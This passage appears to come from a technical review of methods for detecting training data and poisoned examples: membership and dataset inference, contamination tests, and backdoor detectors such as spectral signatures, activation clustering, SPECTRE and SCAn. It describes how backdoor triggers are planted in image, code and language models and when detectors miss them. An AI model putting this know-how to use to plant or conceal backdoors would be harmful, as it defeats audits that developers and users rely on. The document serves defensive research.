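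One concerns the margin, the amount by which a classifier's output favours the correct label. In *Provable Privacy Attacks on Trained Shallow Neural Networks*, Smorodinsky, Vardi and Safran (2024) studied two-class networks with one hidden layer, trained on nearly orthogonal, high-dimensional examples. They proved that if training has converged to a solution of a margin-maximisation problem, then with high probability the output on every training example has the same size, m, and the output on a fresh example is much smaller. If the training examples are split evenly between the two labels, half their outputs are at +m and half at −m, while the outputs on fresh examples are all near 0. With σ equal to m, the average similarity is about 0.57 for the training examples and almost 1 for the fresh ones, so the split-half test would easily separate the two sets.

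The network responds strongly to a training example mainly because it trained on that example, not because of gradient coupling with the others. In the proof, the output on any input is a weighted combination of that input's inner products with the training examples. For a training example, the large term is its inner product with itself, and what the network learned from the other examples contributes little. A test based on spread cannot distinguish an example's effect on its own activation from its effect on other examples.

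Smorodinsky and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments with deeper networks and images of handwritten digits, though their theorem covers only the output of a shallow network. In the second-to-last layer of a deep classifier, class structure probably matters as well. Late in training, classifiers often approach a state called neural collapse, in which activations from the same class contract towards a point and the classes move far apart. With ten equally common classes, about nine in ten pairs of images belong to different classes, so the average similarity can fall even as each class contracts. If the network separates unseen images less clearly by class, more of them will lie between the classes and their average similarity will be higher. Larger activations for training images would have a similar effect, since they increase distances.

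If overfitting produces the difference in spread, the test should improve as the gap between training and test accuracy widens. Zhang and colleagues' results for ResNet-18 on two image collections fit this well:

| Share of training completed | Tiny-ImageNet: accuracy gap | Tiny-ImageNet: F1 | CIFAR-100: accuracy gap | CIFAR-100: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.4 points | 0.66 | 6.0 points | 0.59 |
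| 20% | 26.2 points | 0.86 | 16.5 points | 0.60 |
| 40% | 33.3 points | 0.91 | 24.9 points | 0.88 |
| 80% | 33.4 points | 0.92 | 26.6 points | 1.00 |

On CIFAR-10, however, F1 rose from 0.61 to 0.95 between 20% and 80% of training, while the gap stayed between 6.3 and 6.5 points. This does not refute the explanation, because accuracy misses changes in confidence. Zhang and colleagues did not report the average similarities, which would show whether the explanation is correct.

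Spread may also explain why their test did better than MMD, though they attribute the advantage to measuring dependence directly. A kernel assigns each set an average feature vector. The squared length of that vector is the set's average similarity, and squared MMD is the squared distance between two such vectors. If two vectors point in the same direction and have squared lengths of 0.60 and 0.55, the average similarities differ by 0.05, but the squared MMD is only about 0.001. A slight change in spread can therefore be much easier to detect from average similarity than from MMD, even when the examples are independent.

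### The fixed-batch experiment and its p-value

The formula also applies to the toy experiment with fixed batches, which seemed to be the best evidence for coupling because the network had trained on every point in both sets. The same-batch set's higher score means that its activations were more spread out, which could have happened by chance. A batch contained only 64 points from two classes. Suppose that one set has 32 points from each class and another has 24 and 40, with each class divided equally between the halves. Once the network has separated the classes completely, the less balanced set scores about 12% lower because it has more pairs from the same class. The difference would grow during training as the classes moved apart, as it did in the experiment. Zhang and colleagues do not report the class balance of the two sets. Training in the same batch may also have increased the spread,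 but the experiment cannot separate that effect from chance.

The p-value of about 2 × 10⁻⁵⁴ does not help, because it depends on how many times the researchers shuffled. The Mann-Whitney U-test treats 200 shuffles of one set as 200 independent sets. Its z-score is about (q − ½)√(6N), where q is the probability that a random value from one set is higher than a random value from the other, and N is the number of shuffles of each set. If q differs from ½ at all, the z-score grows in magnitude without limit as N rises, and the p-value shrinks towards zero.

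In the first demonstration, with N = 200 shuffles, the p-value of 5 × 10⁻¹¹ corresponds to a q of about 0.69, meaning that the in-training set had the higher value in roughly 69% of comparisons. The two distributions therefore overlapped considerably. The same two sets would have given a p-value of about 0.0006 with 50 shuffles and about 10⁻³⁸ with 800. Two unseen sets with slightly different spreads would also give a tiny p-value after enough shuffles. In the permutation test that Rindt and colleagues describe, by contrast, more shuffles only bring the p-value closer to a fixed number. With B shuffles, that p-value can never be lower than 1/(B + 1), which is about 0.005 for 200 shuffles.

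The F1 scores are better evidence because they come from many sets and five networks per setting. They show that the spread of activations often reveals whether a network was trained on a set, but they don't show why.

### What this means for poisoned data

This matters for an auditor because poisoned examples often resemble one another. If an attacker has trained a classifier to label every image containing a red square as "dog", those images may have very similar activations. With an average similarity of 0.90 and n = 500, their average HSIC would be about 0.00002. If the reference sets scored 0.00041 (in-training) and 0.00032 (unseen), as in the illustration above, the poisoned set would score far below both. Its distribution would probably overlap with neither, so both Jensen-Shannon divergences would be at their maximum. The published algorithm returns "in-training" only if that reference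 is strictly nearer, so a tie counts as "unseen". The test could therefore label a poisoned set "unseen" because the backdoor worked well. This follows from the algorithm, but nobody has tried it.

The results on unlearned models are also open to question. A developer could lower the score of the removed images by making their activations more alike, without removing their influence, even though Zhang and colleagues suggest that a test of independence is harder to game than a comparison of distributions. Training on random labels might have this effect unintentionally by blurring the boundaries between classes.

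### Experiments that would isolate coupling

The easiest check would reuse the classifiers that Zhang and colleagues trained. Researchers could replace the 200 HSIC values with each set's average similarity and assign each suspect set to the nearer reference. If F1 stayed the same, the test would not need the halves or the shuffling. Researchers could also run the original test on trained and unseen sets with equal average similarity. If it did no better than chance, spread would explain its earlier success.

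Testing for coupling itself requires a real pairing, which fixed batches can supply. With 10,000 points and 64 per batch, there are 156 full batches. Researchers could take two points from each batch, put one in each half and pair them. Because the program assigned points to batches at random, paired points would share nothing systematic except their batch. If the HSIC value for this pairing clearly exceeded the shuffled values, that would be evidence that training in the same batch had linked the activations. The usual permutation p-value would be valid, and repeating the experiment with new networks and batches would show whether the result was reliable.

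A more compute-intensive experiment would retrain many models on randomly chosen training sets. For two groups of examples, S₁ and S₂, some models would train on both, some on only one and some on neither, with several random seeds for each case. Zhang and colleagues cite an unlearning check that trains multiple models on different splits of the data, though for another purpose. Comparing activations on S₁ between models that did and did not train on S₂ would measure the coupling from S₂ to S₁. Most importantly, the experiment would test whether this effect is larger when the model has also trained on S₁. If S₂ changes the activations on S₁ just as much when S₁ is unseen, coupling exists but cannot be used to tell whether S₁ was in the training data.

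## Can a set of texts be shown to have been in a language model's training data?

Zhang and colleagues ran the split-half test only on image models. Copyright holders and benchmark designers have been asking the same question about language models, and researchers have mostly tried to answer it using the probabilities a model assigns to the texts. This research shows how easy it is to mistake an ordinary difference between two sets of texts for evidence of training.

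### Single texts

Training raises the probability that a language model assigns to its training texts. The simplest form of membership inference therefore labels a text as training data if the model's loss on it is below a threshold. But clichés and legal boilerplate have a low loss whether or not the model trained on them, so most methods correct for how predictable a text is. Min-K% Prob scores a text using only its least probable tokens. Other methods divide the loss by the text's compressed size or compare it with a second model's loss. The usual measure of success is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen training text gets a higher membership score than a randomly chosen unseen one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

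Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tested such attacks on models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. The models had been trained on the Pile, a public collection of text from more than 20 kinds of source. In most settings the attacks did barely better than guessing. Duan and colleagues attribute this to the huge training set, the small number of times the models went through it, and the fuzzy boundary between seen and unseen text.

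Earlier studies had reported better results because of how they chose their texts. The WikiMIA benchmark takes its training texts from Wikipedia pages on events before 2017 and its unseen texts from pages on events after the start of 2023. In *LLM Dataset Inference*, Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024) found that Min-K% Prob had an AUC of nearly 0.7 on WikiMIA but only about 0.5 on Wikipedia articles from the Pile's own training and validation sets. They then replaced WikiMIA's training texts with validation articles that the models had not trained on. The AUC was still 0.7, so the method had been detecting the articles' age.

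This problem is revealed by a blind baseline, a classifier that uses only the texts and never queries the model. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, trained one on the words in WikiMIA's texts. It identified 94.7% of the training texts while wrongly flagging 5% of the unseen ones. The best published attack identified 43.2% at the same error rate, even though it could query the model. Blind baselines outperformed the published attacks on all eight benchmarks in the paper, including one whose training and unseen texts were research papers posted only a month apart.

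A fair evaluation needs two exchangeable sets, meaning that without the model, nobody could tell better than chance which set a text came from. Randomly splitting a collection before training produces such sets.

Attacks that use little compute might fail on exchangeable sets only because they are crude. To test this, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained more than 4,000 models on web text for *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025). Their attack, LiRA, used 128 reference models, some trained on the text in question and some not, and checked which group's losses better matched the loss of the model under investigation. When each model made a single pass through the amount of data usually recommended for its size, the AUC stayed below 0.7. For the largest model, with about a billion parameters, it was 0.553. A smaller model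 that made one pass through much less data than recommended was easier to attack, with an AUC of 0.753.

Many verdicts on individual texts also flipped when the researchers changed the random seed. The ranking was more useful. Of the 1,000 texts with the most suspicious scores, 713 were training texts. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) likewise recommends LiRA for ranking examples, after finding that LiRA's precision drops substantially when models don't overfit and the attacker makes realistic assumptions about how common training examples are.

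Newer attacks extract somewhat more signal from each text. In *Anchored or Drifting*, Łapacz and Pawlak (2026) have the model continue a text, then repeatedly continue its own output. Over these rounds, training texts lose their original content more slowly than unseen ones. Across language and image models, adding this signal to existing attacks roughly doubled the share of training examples caught at a 1% false positive rate, but raised the AUC by only about 5%.

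### Dataset inference

A signal too weak to classify one text can still be strong evidence when it recurs across a thousand. Dataset inference uses this to decide whether a whole set was in the training data. Maini and colleagues' version for language models has four steps:

1. Collect the suspect texts and a held-out set of similar texts that the model cannot have trained on, such as an author's unpublished drafts. Split each set into two parts.
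2. Score every text with several membership inference methods.
3. On the first parts, fit a linear model that combines the scores so as to separate suspect from held-out texts as well as possible.
4. Apply the linear model to the second parts and use a t-test to compare the averages.

If m(x) is the combined score, with higher values for texts that look unseen, the null hypothesis is

E[m(held-out)] ≤ E[m(suspect)].

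Rejecting it counts as evidence that the model trained on the suspect set.

A score that barely separates single texts can still give strong evidence about a large set. Suppose the scores in both sets are normally distributed with the same spread, and their averages differ by d standard deviations. The AUC for single texts is then Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so an AUC of 0.55 means d is about 0.18. With n texts in each set, the test statistic is about d√(n/2). For 100 texts that is 1.3, with an unconvincing p-value of 0.10. For 1,000 texts it is 4.0, with a p-value of about 0.00004.

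Maini and colleagues tested the method on Pythia, a family of open models trained on the Pile. It gave p-values below 0.1 for training texts from every subset of the Pile, and above 0.5 whenever both sets came from the validation data. About 1,000 texts were enough to get these results, though a threshold of 0.1 is lenient for an accusation.

### False accusations from a mismatched held-out set

The p-value does not depend on what causes the difference in scores. If the held-out texts are slightly harder to predict than the suspect texts, a large enough sample will produce a tiny p-value even if the model trained on neither set.

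Dataset inference can wrongly identify texts as training data even when both sets being compared come from one author. Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, collected 1,400 posts by a single blogger, shuffled them and fine-tuned a small Pythia model on 450. They then ran dataset inference on two groups of the remaining posts. The test identified one group as training data, with p-values of 0.002 or lower, although the model had trained on neither. A text classifier could barely tell the two groups apart (AUC between 0.52 and 0.59).

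Zhao and colleagues explain that each post has its own topic and vocabulary. The t-test probably made the problem worse, because it treats passages as independent even when several come from the same post. They also warn that an accuser could deliberately submit held-out texts that don't match.

They solve this by generating the held-out set. They cut the suspect documents into passages of at most 64 tokens, shuffle them, and fine-tune a separate language model on some of the passages. This model is then given the opening of each remaining passage and generates a new ending. The real endings become the suspect set, and the generated endings become the held-out set. A text classifier separated the two sets with an AUC of only 0.522, compared with 0.990 when they used GPT-4 paraphrases instead.

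Because the generated endings still differ somewhat from the real ones, Zhao and colleagues train two classifiers to tell them apart. One uses only the text, and the other also uses the membership scores from the model under investigation. If the model trained on the real endings, the second classifier should do better. For blog posts used in training, adding the scores raised the AUC from 0.538 to 0.556 (p = 0.01). For posts the model had not trained on, the AUC rose only from 0.538 to 0.539 (p = 0.13). At a threshold of 0.05, the method also gave the right answer for training and unseen texts from all 16 subsets of the Pile they tried. However, four of the 16 unseen sets were close to the threshold, with p-values between 0.06 and 0.09, although Zhao and colleagues write that all were above 0.1.

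The method depends on the text classifier detecting every relevant difference between real and generated text. A large language model's loss may reflect differences in style that the small classifier misses, which would look like evidence of training. However, generated text tends to be more predictable than human text, whereas training makes the real endings more predictable. The researchers therefore restrict the weights on the membership scores to positive values, so that greater predictability in the generated endings can't count as evidence of training.

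### A probe on the residual stream

All these methods use only the model's outputs. An auditor with the weights could also inspect the residual stream, the vector for each token to which every layer adds its result. If the model represents texts it was trained on differently from other texts, a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on these activations) might detect the difference before it shows in the output.

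*Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) tests this idea more carefully than earlier work. An earlier probe reached an AUC of 0.698 on WikiMIA, but WikiMIA's two sets are easy to tell apart without a model. On language models that Oren, Meister and colleagues had deliberately contaminated with benchmark questions, the same probe's AUC was only 0.540 for a benchmark that appeared once in the training data and 0.519 for one that appeared twice.

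An auditor can subtract a blind classifier's accuracy from the probe's and test the largest difference across layers, but in Braun's simulations the false positive rate depended on an arbitrary choice, the number of features in the blind classifier. The simulated activations contained no trace of training, yet the test reported contamination at a rate of 0.03 with 96 features, 0.53 with 400 and 0.99 with 1,200. A classifier with more features has more to estimate from the same few hundred examples, so its accuracy fell and the probe seemed to have an advantage.

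Braun's solution is to test how the probe's accuracy changes with depth. Let A_ℓ be the accuracy at layer ℓ, B the accuracy of the blind classifier, and w_ℓ a set of weights that add up to zero. Then

Σ w_ℓ(A_ℓ − B) = Σ w_ℓA_ℓ,

and the blind classifier no longer matters. But ordinary differences in wording may also be easier to detect at some depths than at others. To correct for this, Braun splits unseen texts into two groups that differ in wording about as much as the suspect and reference sets do. A probe trained to separate these groups has accuracy P_ℓ, and the final statistic is

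T = Σ w_ℓ(A_ℓ − P_ℓ).

To get a p-value, Braun shuffles the labels "suspect" and "reference", refits the probe and recalculates the statistic many times.

On WikiMIA, a blind classifier was right 86% of the time, so the procedure returns no verdict. On exchangeable texts from the Pile, it found no sign of training in any of four comparisons, which is unsurprising because the models had seen each text about once.

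The contaminated models were a better test. Oren and colleagues had randomly chosen some questions from PIQA, a benchmark of everyday physical reasoning, and inserted them into the training data 7 or 50 times. Braun compared these with the questions they had left out, and a blind classifier identified which group a question came from only about 51% of the time.

| Copies in training data | Text given to the model | p-value, first version | p-value, corrected |
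|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | full record | 0.210 | 0.312 |
| 50 | question only | 0.080 | 0.221 |
| 7 | full record | 0.0075 | 0.0745 |
| 7 | question only | 0.909 | 0.803 |

The one significant result was suspicious, since 7 copies should leave a weaker trace than 50. The first version treated the baseline P_ℓ as exactly known, but the baseline comes from one random split of the unseen texts. Braun repeated the split with eight seeds. In the case that had seemed significant, the baseline's standard deviation was 1.31 times that of the shuffled statistics. Including this variation multiplies the total standard deviation by √(1 + 1.31²), or about 1.65. The result is then 1.5 standard deviations from zero instead of 2.4, and its p-value rises from 0.0075 to 0.0745.

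Braun therefore found no contamination in models that had certainly trained on the questions. The activations may contain a trace that the probe missed. The probe was linear, and because the weights add up to zero, a signal of similar strength at nearly every layer would largely cancel out. Still, a different test on the outputs of the model with 50 copies showed that it had clearly memorised the benchmark.

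### Tests based on training order

That test uses the order of the examples, so it does not need a matched held-out set. If the order is random, it does not depend on what the examples say, so differences in topic or style cannot explain why a model assigns that order a higher probability than other orders.

Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, apply this to benchmarks, which people usually download as files with a fixed order. The null hypothesis is that the model is independent of the benchmark. If every order was equally likely when its designers published it, the model should on average give the published order no higher a probability than any other. The researchers divide the file into blocks of neighbouring examples and calculate for each block

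s = log p(published order) − average log p(shuffled orders).

A t-test then checks whether the average of s is above zero.

Oren and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia text and various benchmarks. For three benchmarks that appeared once, the p-values were between 0.16 and 0.48. For benchmarks that appeared ten times, the p-values were 2 × 10⁻¹¹ or lower, and for PIQA, which appeared 50 times, the p-value was too small for the computer to represent. Detection became reliable at about four copies. They also tested well-known open models on eight benchmarks and found little evidence of contamination.

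*MEGAVERSE* (2023) later used the test on 7-billion-parameter models and reported contamination with several multilingual benchmarks at a significance level of 0.001. Some of these results may be false positives. One of the benchmarks, XQuAD, has several questions about each paragraph. If the file keeps them together, a model may assign the published order a higher probability even if it wasn't trained on it.

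A positive result is evidence that the model was trained on the examples together. The dependence arises because neighbouring examples were in the same stretch of text, so the model learned to predict each one from those before it. This does not require gradient coupling between separate training steps. The test would therefore be of little use for poisoned documents scattered across the web, which have no published order.

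*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the order of the training steps. A palimpsest is a parchment on which older writing remains faintly visible under newer writing. Language models similarly retain recent training examples better than earlier ones because later steps partly undo the effects of earlier steps, which is gradient coupling summed over the training run.

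Their test asks whether one model derives from another, for instance by fine-tuning. They take a sample of the original model's training texts and calculate ρ, the Spearman rank correlation between each text's log-probability under the suspect model and its position in the training order. Under the null hypothesis, the suspect model is independent of that order. If the developer shuffled the data, ρ should then be close to zero whatever the texts contain. For n texts, the test statistic is

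t = ρ√((n − 2)/(1 − ρ²)).

The observed correlations were small, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many texts. A correlation of 0.01 gives t = 1 with 10,000 texts, which is not statistically significant. With a million texts, it gives t = 10 and a p-value of about 10⁻²³.

Kuditipudi and colleagues tested over 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo, another family of open models, and obtained p-values of at most 10⁻⁸ for all but six. In one OLMo model, the order of the first pass through the data was still detectable after training on another 2.3 trillion tokens. They also found that the documentation of a popular Pythia model was wrong. The model's developers said it was trained on a version of the Pile without duplicates, but its probabilities matched the training order of the original version (p = 10⁻⁶⁰).

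An auditor could use the same method to check a developer's training records, but it would not reveal an omission. If a developer deleted 250 poisoned documents from the records, the millions that remained would still show the expected correlation. The test also does not identify which examples affected which others.

### Expert routing in fine-tuned models

The evidence from activations is more encouraging for fine-tuning data. In *When Routing Reveals Membership*, Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many specialised subnetworks. Operators sometimes record this routing to monitor the system. The researchers fine-tuned several copies of a model on different texts from the same domain. They used all but one copy to train a classifier to recognise fine-tuning data, then tested it on the remaining copy. Blind classifiers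 were near chance on these texts.

Adding routing information increased the share of training texts caught at a 1% false positive rate by 2.7 to 9.4 percentage points across all nine combinations of three models and three domains. For OLMoE fine-tuned on research papers, the share rose from 86.9% to 95.3%. In that case, the outputs alone already gave an AUC of 0.991, so an auditor could do well without the routing data.

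The gain was about as large when the researchers froze the router during fine-tuning. A frozen router cannot memorise anything, so its choices must have changed because its input activations had changed. Tan and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning leaves membership information in the activations and that routing exposes part of it. Unlike Braun's probe, their classifier could learn from labelled examples from similar fine-tuned models.

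### What makes detection easier

Texts are much easier to identify when a model has trained on them more than once. Hayes and colleagues trained one model for a single pass through a dataset and another for two passes through half of it, so both trained on the same number of tokens. The AUC was 0.620 for the first and 0.744 for the second. In a separate experiment with a larger model, the AUC rose from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten. Hayes and colleagues also found that texts from late in training were generally easier to identify. Fine-tuning comes last in training and often uses a small dataset, which may be why Tan and colleagues did so much better than researchers working on pretraining data.

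An auditor needs more texts when the signal in each is weaker. *Membership and Dataset Inference Attacks on Large Audio Generative Models* (Proboszcz, Korszun et al., 2025) found that dataset inference needed only 20 clips for a model trained on 46,000 clips. The best single-clip attack on that model had an AUC of 0.705. At that AUC, the earlier formula gives a p-value of about 0.01 with 20 clips per set. For a model trained on about 4,000 hours of audio, single-clip attacks were close to chance and dataset inference needed 900 clips.

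Access to the developer's records seems to matter more than access to the model's activations. A random split made before training provides an exchangeable held-out set, and a shuffled training order provides an exact null hypothesis. Output probabilities have been enough to detect training data when either one was available. Braun detected nothing despite having access to every activation and an exchangeable set.

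If an auditor had all 250 poisoned documents from Souly and colleagues' experiments and a perfectly matched held-out set, an AUC of 0.55 would give a p-value of about 0.02. An auditor who knew the recipe could generate the held-out set by combining new text openings with the same trigger and new random tokens. But if the backdoor works, the trigger will make random tokens more probable in the new documents too. The new documents might then score almost the same as the originals, and dataset inference could miss the poisoning because the model had generalised from it. Replacing the trigger with a harmless phrase and comparing the random tokens' probabilities would be a better test for the backdoor, though it would not show which documents the model had trained on.

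## Do poisoned examples stand out from the rest of a training set?

Dataset inference starts from a set of texts that someone already suspects, but a developer worried about poisoning usually has the whole training set and doesn't know which examples are bad. Several detectors use a model trained on the whole set, including the poison, and search for a minority of examples whose activations differ from those of other examples with the same label.

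### Spectral signatures

*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) is the starting point for this work. A spectral signature is a direction along which a class's activations vary unusually strongly because the class contains a poisoned subgroup. Suppose an attacker adds pictures of planes to an image collection, each with a small mark and the label "bird". The "bird" class now contains real birds and marked planes. If the network has learned to rely on the mark, the two groups have different activations, so the activations in the class vary strongly along the line between the groups.

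The method has five steps:

1. Train the network on the whole training set.
2. For one class, record the activation hᵢ of every example at a late layer and subtract the class average h̄.
3. Put the centred activations into a matrix, one row per example, and find its top right singular vector v. This is the direction, of length 1, along which the activations vary most.
4. Give each example the score ((hᵢ − h̄)·v)².
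5. Remove the examples with the highest scores, do the same for the other classes, and retrain from scratch.

The auditor must set an upper limit on the number of poisoned examples, and the algorithm removes 1.5 times that number from every class. It does this even if the training set is clean, so it filters the data but does not detect whether anyone poisoned it. On CIFAR-10, with a limit of 250, it would discard 3,750 images, of which at least 3,500 would be clean.

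### How far apart the groups must be

Tran and colleagues prove a lemma about when this works. Let ε be the poisoned share of the class, and let μ_D and μ_W be the average activations of the clean and poisoned examples. Let σ² be an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. If

‖μ_D − μ_W‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε,

then some cut-off on the score separates the groups almost completely. Less than a fraction ε of the clean examples score above it, and less than a fraction ε of the poisoned ones score below it.

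The condition comes from the covariance of the mixed class. With Δ = μ_D − μ_W, and Σ_D and Σ_W for the covariances of the two groups, it is

(1 − ε)Σ_D + εΣ_W + ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ.

The last term adds a variance of ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖² along the line between the two averages. The top singular vector is guaranteed to point roughly along that line only if this added variance clearly exceeds the ordinary variance, which can be as large as σ².

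If 5% of a class is poisoned, the guarantee requires the averages to be √(6/0.05), or about 11, standard deviations apart. The extra variance is then 0.05 × 0.95 × 120σ² = 5.7σ², which easily exceeds the ordinary variance. If only 0.1% of the class is poisoned and the distance stays the same, the extra variance falls to 0.12σ², and the top singular vector will probably describe some ordinary difference between birds, such as the background. The guarantee would now require a distance of about 77σ. Rare poison is hard to find because it contributes so little to the total variation, even when each poisoned example is very unusual. The finite-sample version of the lemma also requires more data as the poisoned fraction ε falls, roughly in proportion to 1/ε.

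### Results on CIFAR-10

Tran and colleagues tested the method by adding 250 or 500 mislabelled images to one class of CIFAR-10. Each was marked with a single altered pixel or a small X or L. In many cases 250 images were enough to create a backdoor that worked on more than 90% of marked test images, while accuracy on ordinary images stayed between 92% and 93%, about the same as for a clean network.

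The poisoned examples were visible in the singular values of the class they were added to. Adding marked images of planes to the bird class raised its top singular value from 1,194 to 1,613, and adding marked images of cars to the cat class raised its top singular value from 1,017 to 1,884. The second singular value rose much less, from 1,116 to 1,207 for birds and from 892 to 1,031 for cats.

These figures also show that the lemma's condition is stricter than necessary. The poison moved the average activation by 6.2 for birds and 7.3 for cats. If each class contained 500 poisoned images out of 5,500, which fits the reported values, the distance between the poisoned and clean groups was 11 times as large. That distance is about 4 times the largest standard deviation of the clean birds and 5.6 times that of the clean cats, whereas the lemma would require about 8 times.

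Removing the top scorers and retraining largely eliminated the backdoors. These are some of the attacks with 250 poisoned images:

| Attacker's label | Backdoor success before removal | Poisoned images missed | Success after retraining | Same error in a clean network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 74.2% | 57 | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| Cat | 83.3% | 24 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Frog | 88.8% | 10 | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Dog | 89.8% | 7 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
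| Deer | 99.3% | 0 | 1.1% | 1.0% |

The filter generally missed fewer images when the backdoor was stronger. Even the 57 images it missed in the "bird" attack were too few to recreate the backdoor. Tran and colleagues also applied the method directly to the images, without a network, and the signal was too weak to detect, so the separation arises in training.

### Activation clustering

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) presents a method for checking whether a class contains any poisoned examples. The method takes each example's activations from the last hidden layer and compresses them to ten numbers. It then divides each class into two groups with 2-means, which looks for the split that minimises the total squared distance between the examples and their group's average.

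2-means always returns two groups, so Chen and colleagues need a further check to tell whether one is poisoned. The simplest is to compare the groups' sizes. Clean classes split fairly evenly, 70/30 at most, while most classes with 15% poison split 85/15. The most reliable check is to retrain the network without the suspicious group and see how it classifies those examples. When an attacker had labelled marked 9s as "0", the new network classified most of them as 9s. This also reveals which class the poisoned images came from.

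With 10% of each class poisoned, the method sorted 99.97% of handwritten digits correctly, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw pixels. It made no mistakes on a set of film reviews where the attacker had added a signature to positive reviews and labelled them negative.

These poisoning rates are high, and 2-means has the same difficulty with rare poison as the spectral method. Splitting off the poisoned group reduces the average squared distance by ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖², while cutting a bell-shaped clean group in half reduces it by about 0.64σ². With 5% poison, 2-means therefore picks the correct split only if the two groups' averages are more than 3.7σ apart in the compressed activations. With 0.1% poison, they must be more than 25σ apart. Subtle triggers also make the groups harder to separate. The survey *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*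 (2021) notes that poisoned and clean activations separate poorly when the trigger is a single pixel on CIFAR-10 images.

### SPECTRE

Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *SPECTRE*, used a single-pixel trigger to find out where the original spectral method breaks down. They disguised trucks as deer and measured how often the backdoor worked after each defence:

| Poisoned images | No defence | Spectral signatures | SPECTRE |
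|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | 62.7% | 83.4% | 0.0% |
| 250 | 89.0% | 88.0% | 0.1% |
| 500 | 94.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

With 125 poisoned images, the original method made the backdoor stronger because it removed clean images and left the poisoned ones in place. It also failed with 250, although it had worked well with that number in most of Tran and colleagues' attacks, so its success also depends on the choice of trigger and labels.

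The original method fails when clean examples vary more in some other direction than the full training set does in the direction that separates out the poison. SPECTRE corrects this by whitening, which rescales the activations so that clean examples vary equally in all directions. Suppose clean activations have a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 1 in another, and the 2.5% of examples that are poisoned lie 8 units away in the second direction. The poison raises the variance in the second direction from 1 to about 2.6. The variance in the first direction is 100, so the top singular vector points along the first direction and misses the poison. After whitening, the variances are 1 and about 2.6, and the vector points towards the poison.

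Whitening requires the covariance of the clean examples, but the auditor doesn't know which examples are clean. SPECTRE therefore estimates the covariance with robust statistics, which a small share of outliers cannot distort much. In the attack with 125 images, SPECTRE found none of them without whitening, 51 with whitening based on the ordinary covariance, and 124 with whitening based on the robust estimate. Its outlier score also uses more than one direction, giving the most weight to those in which the whitened data still vary unusually.

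SPECTRE still needs an estimate of how much of the training data is poisoned, but it can identify the class the attacker targeted, and did so for every attack with a success rate above 33%.

### SCAn

In *Demon in the Variant*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019) use the other classes to learn what normal variation looks like. Their detector, SCAn, treats each activation as the sum of an identity, shared by every example of a class, and a variation that follows the same distribution in all classes. In face recognition, the identity is the person and the variation includes pose and lighting. SCAn estimates the covariance S of the variation from a small clean dataset.

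It then tests whether one identity or two fit each class better. If μ is the identity of the whole class and μ₁ and μ₂ are those of the two proposed subgroups, the statistic is

J = Σ [(r − μ)ᵀS⁻¹(r − μ) − (r − μⱼ)ᵀS⁻¹(r − μⱼ)],

where r runs over the activations in the class and μⱼ is the identity of the subgroup that r belongs to. Splitting any class in two improves the fit somewhat, so SCAn flags only classes whose J is far above the median for all classes.

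On ordinary backdoors in a traffic-sign classifier, the detectors SCAn and activation clustering both caught 95% of poisoned classes without flagging any clean ones. Attacks designed to evade these detectors can remove the separation between poisoned and clean examples that they rely on. Against one such attack, activation clustering wrongly flagged 77.5% of clean classes when set to catch 95% of poisoned ones, while SCAn flagged 0.15%.

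SCAn is therefore more robust and also classifies each class as poisoned or clean, but it needs clean data. In one experiment, clean images equal to 0.3% of the dataset were enough. SCAn also assumes that all classes vary in the same way, which is plausible for faces and road signs. Tang and colleagues tested it only on images.

### Spectral signatures in code models

Researchers who study models of computer code have often reported that spectral signatures work poorly. Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2026) examined whether poor settings were to blame in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*. Their models summarised Python functions in English. The attacker wanted a model to describe any function containing the trigger as one that loads safely from disk. The trigger was a fixed piece of code, a randomly varied one, or one adapted to the surrounding function. Without a defence,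 every attack had a 100% success rate, even when only 1% of the training examples were poisoned.

Earlier studies had usually scored examples on the top 10 singular vectors and removed 1.5 times the expected amount of poison. Le and colleagues compared this with 28 combinations of settings, varying the number of vectors, the share of data removed and the model that supplied the activations. These are the cases in which tuning lowered the attack's success:

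| Trigger | Poisoned share | Success with usual settings | Success with best settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 5% | 98.3% | 28.1% |
| Fixed | 10% | 100% | 42.1% |
| Randomly varied | 5% | 100% | 4.3% |
| Randomly varied | 10% | 100% | 99.0% |
| Adapted | 10% | 39.0% | 13.7% |

Le and colleagues write that the usual settings were suboptimal in six of the nine scenarios, but their results show a difference in attack success in only five. In the other four, both settings reduced attack success to zero.

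Three of those four had only 1% poison, which seems to contradict the lemma. But the researchers' combinations removed 10% or 15% of the data, so with 1% poison the filter could discard nine or more clean examples for every poisoned one and still remove all the poison. With 10% poison, it could discard far fewer. The number of singular vectors also made a large difference at 1% poison. Attacks succeeded 97.8% of the time on average when the filter used one to three vectors, but only 10.8% of the time when it used ten or more. This fits the explanation that rare poison adds too little variance to show up in the first few singular vectors. At higher poison rates, using fewer vectors appeared slightly better, but the confidence intervals overlap.

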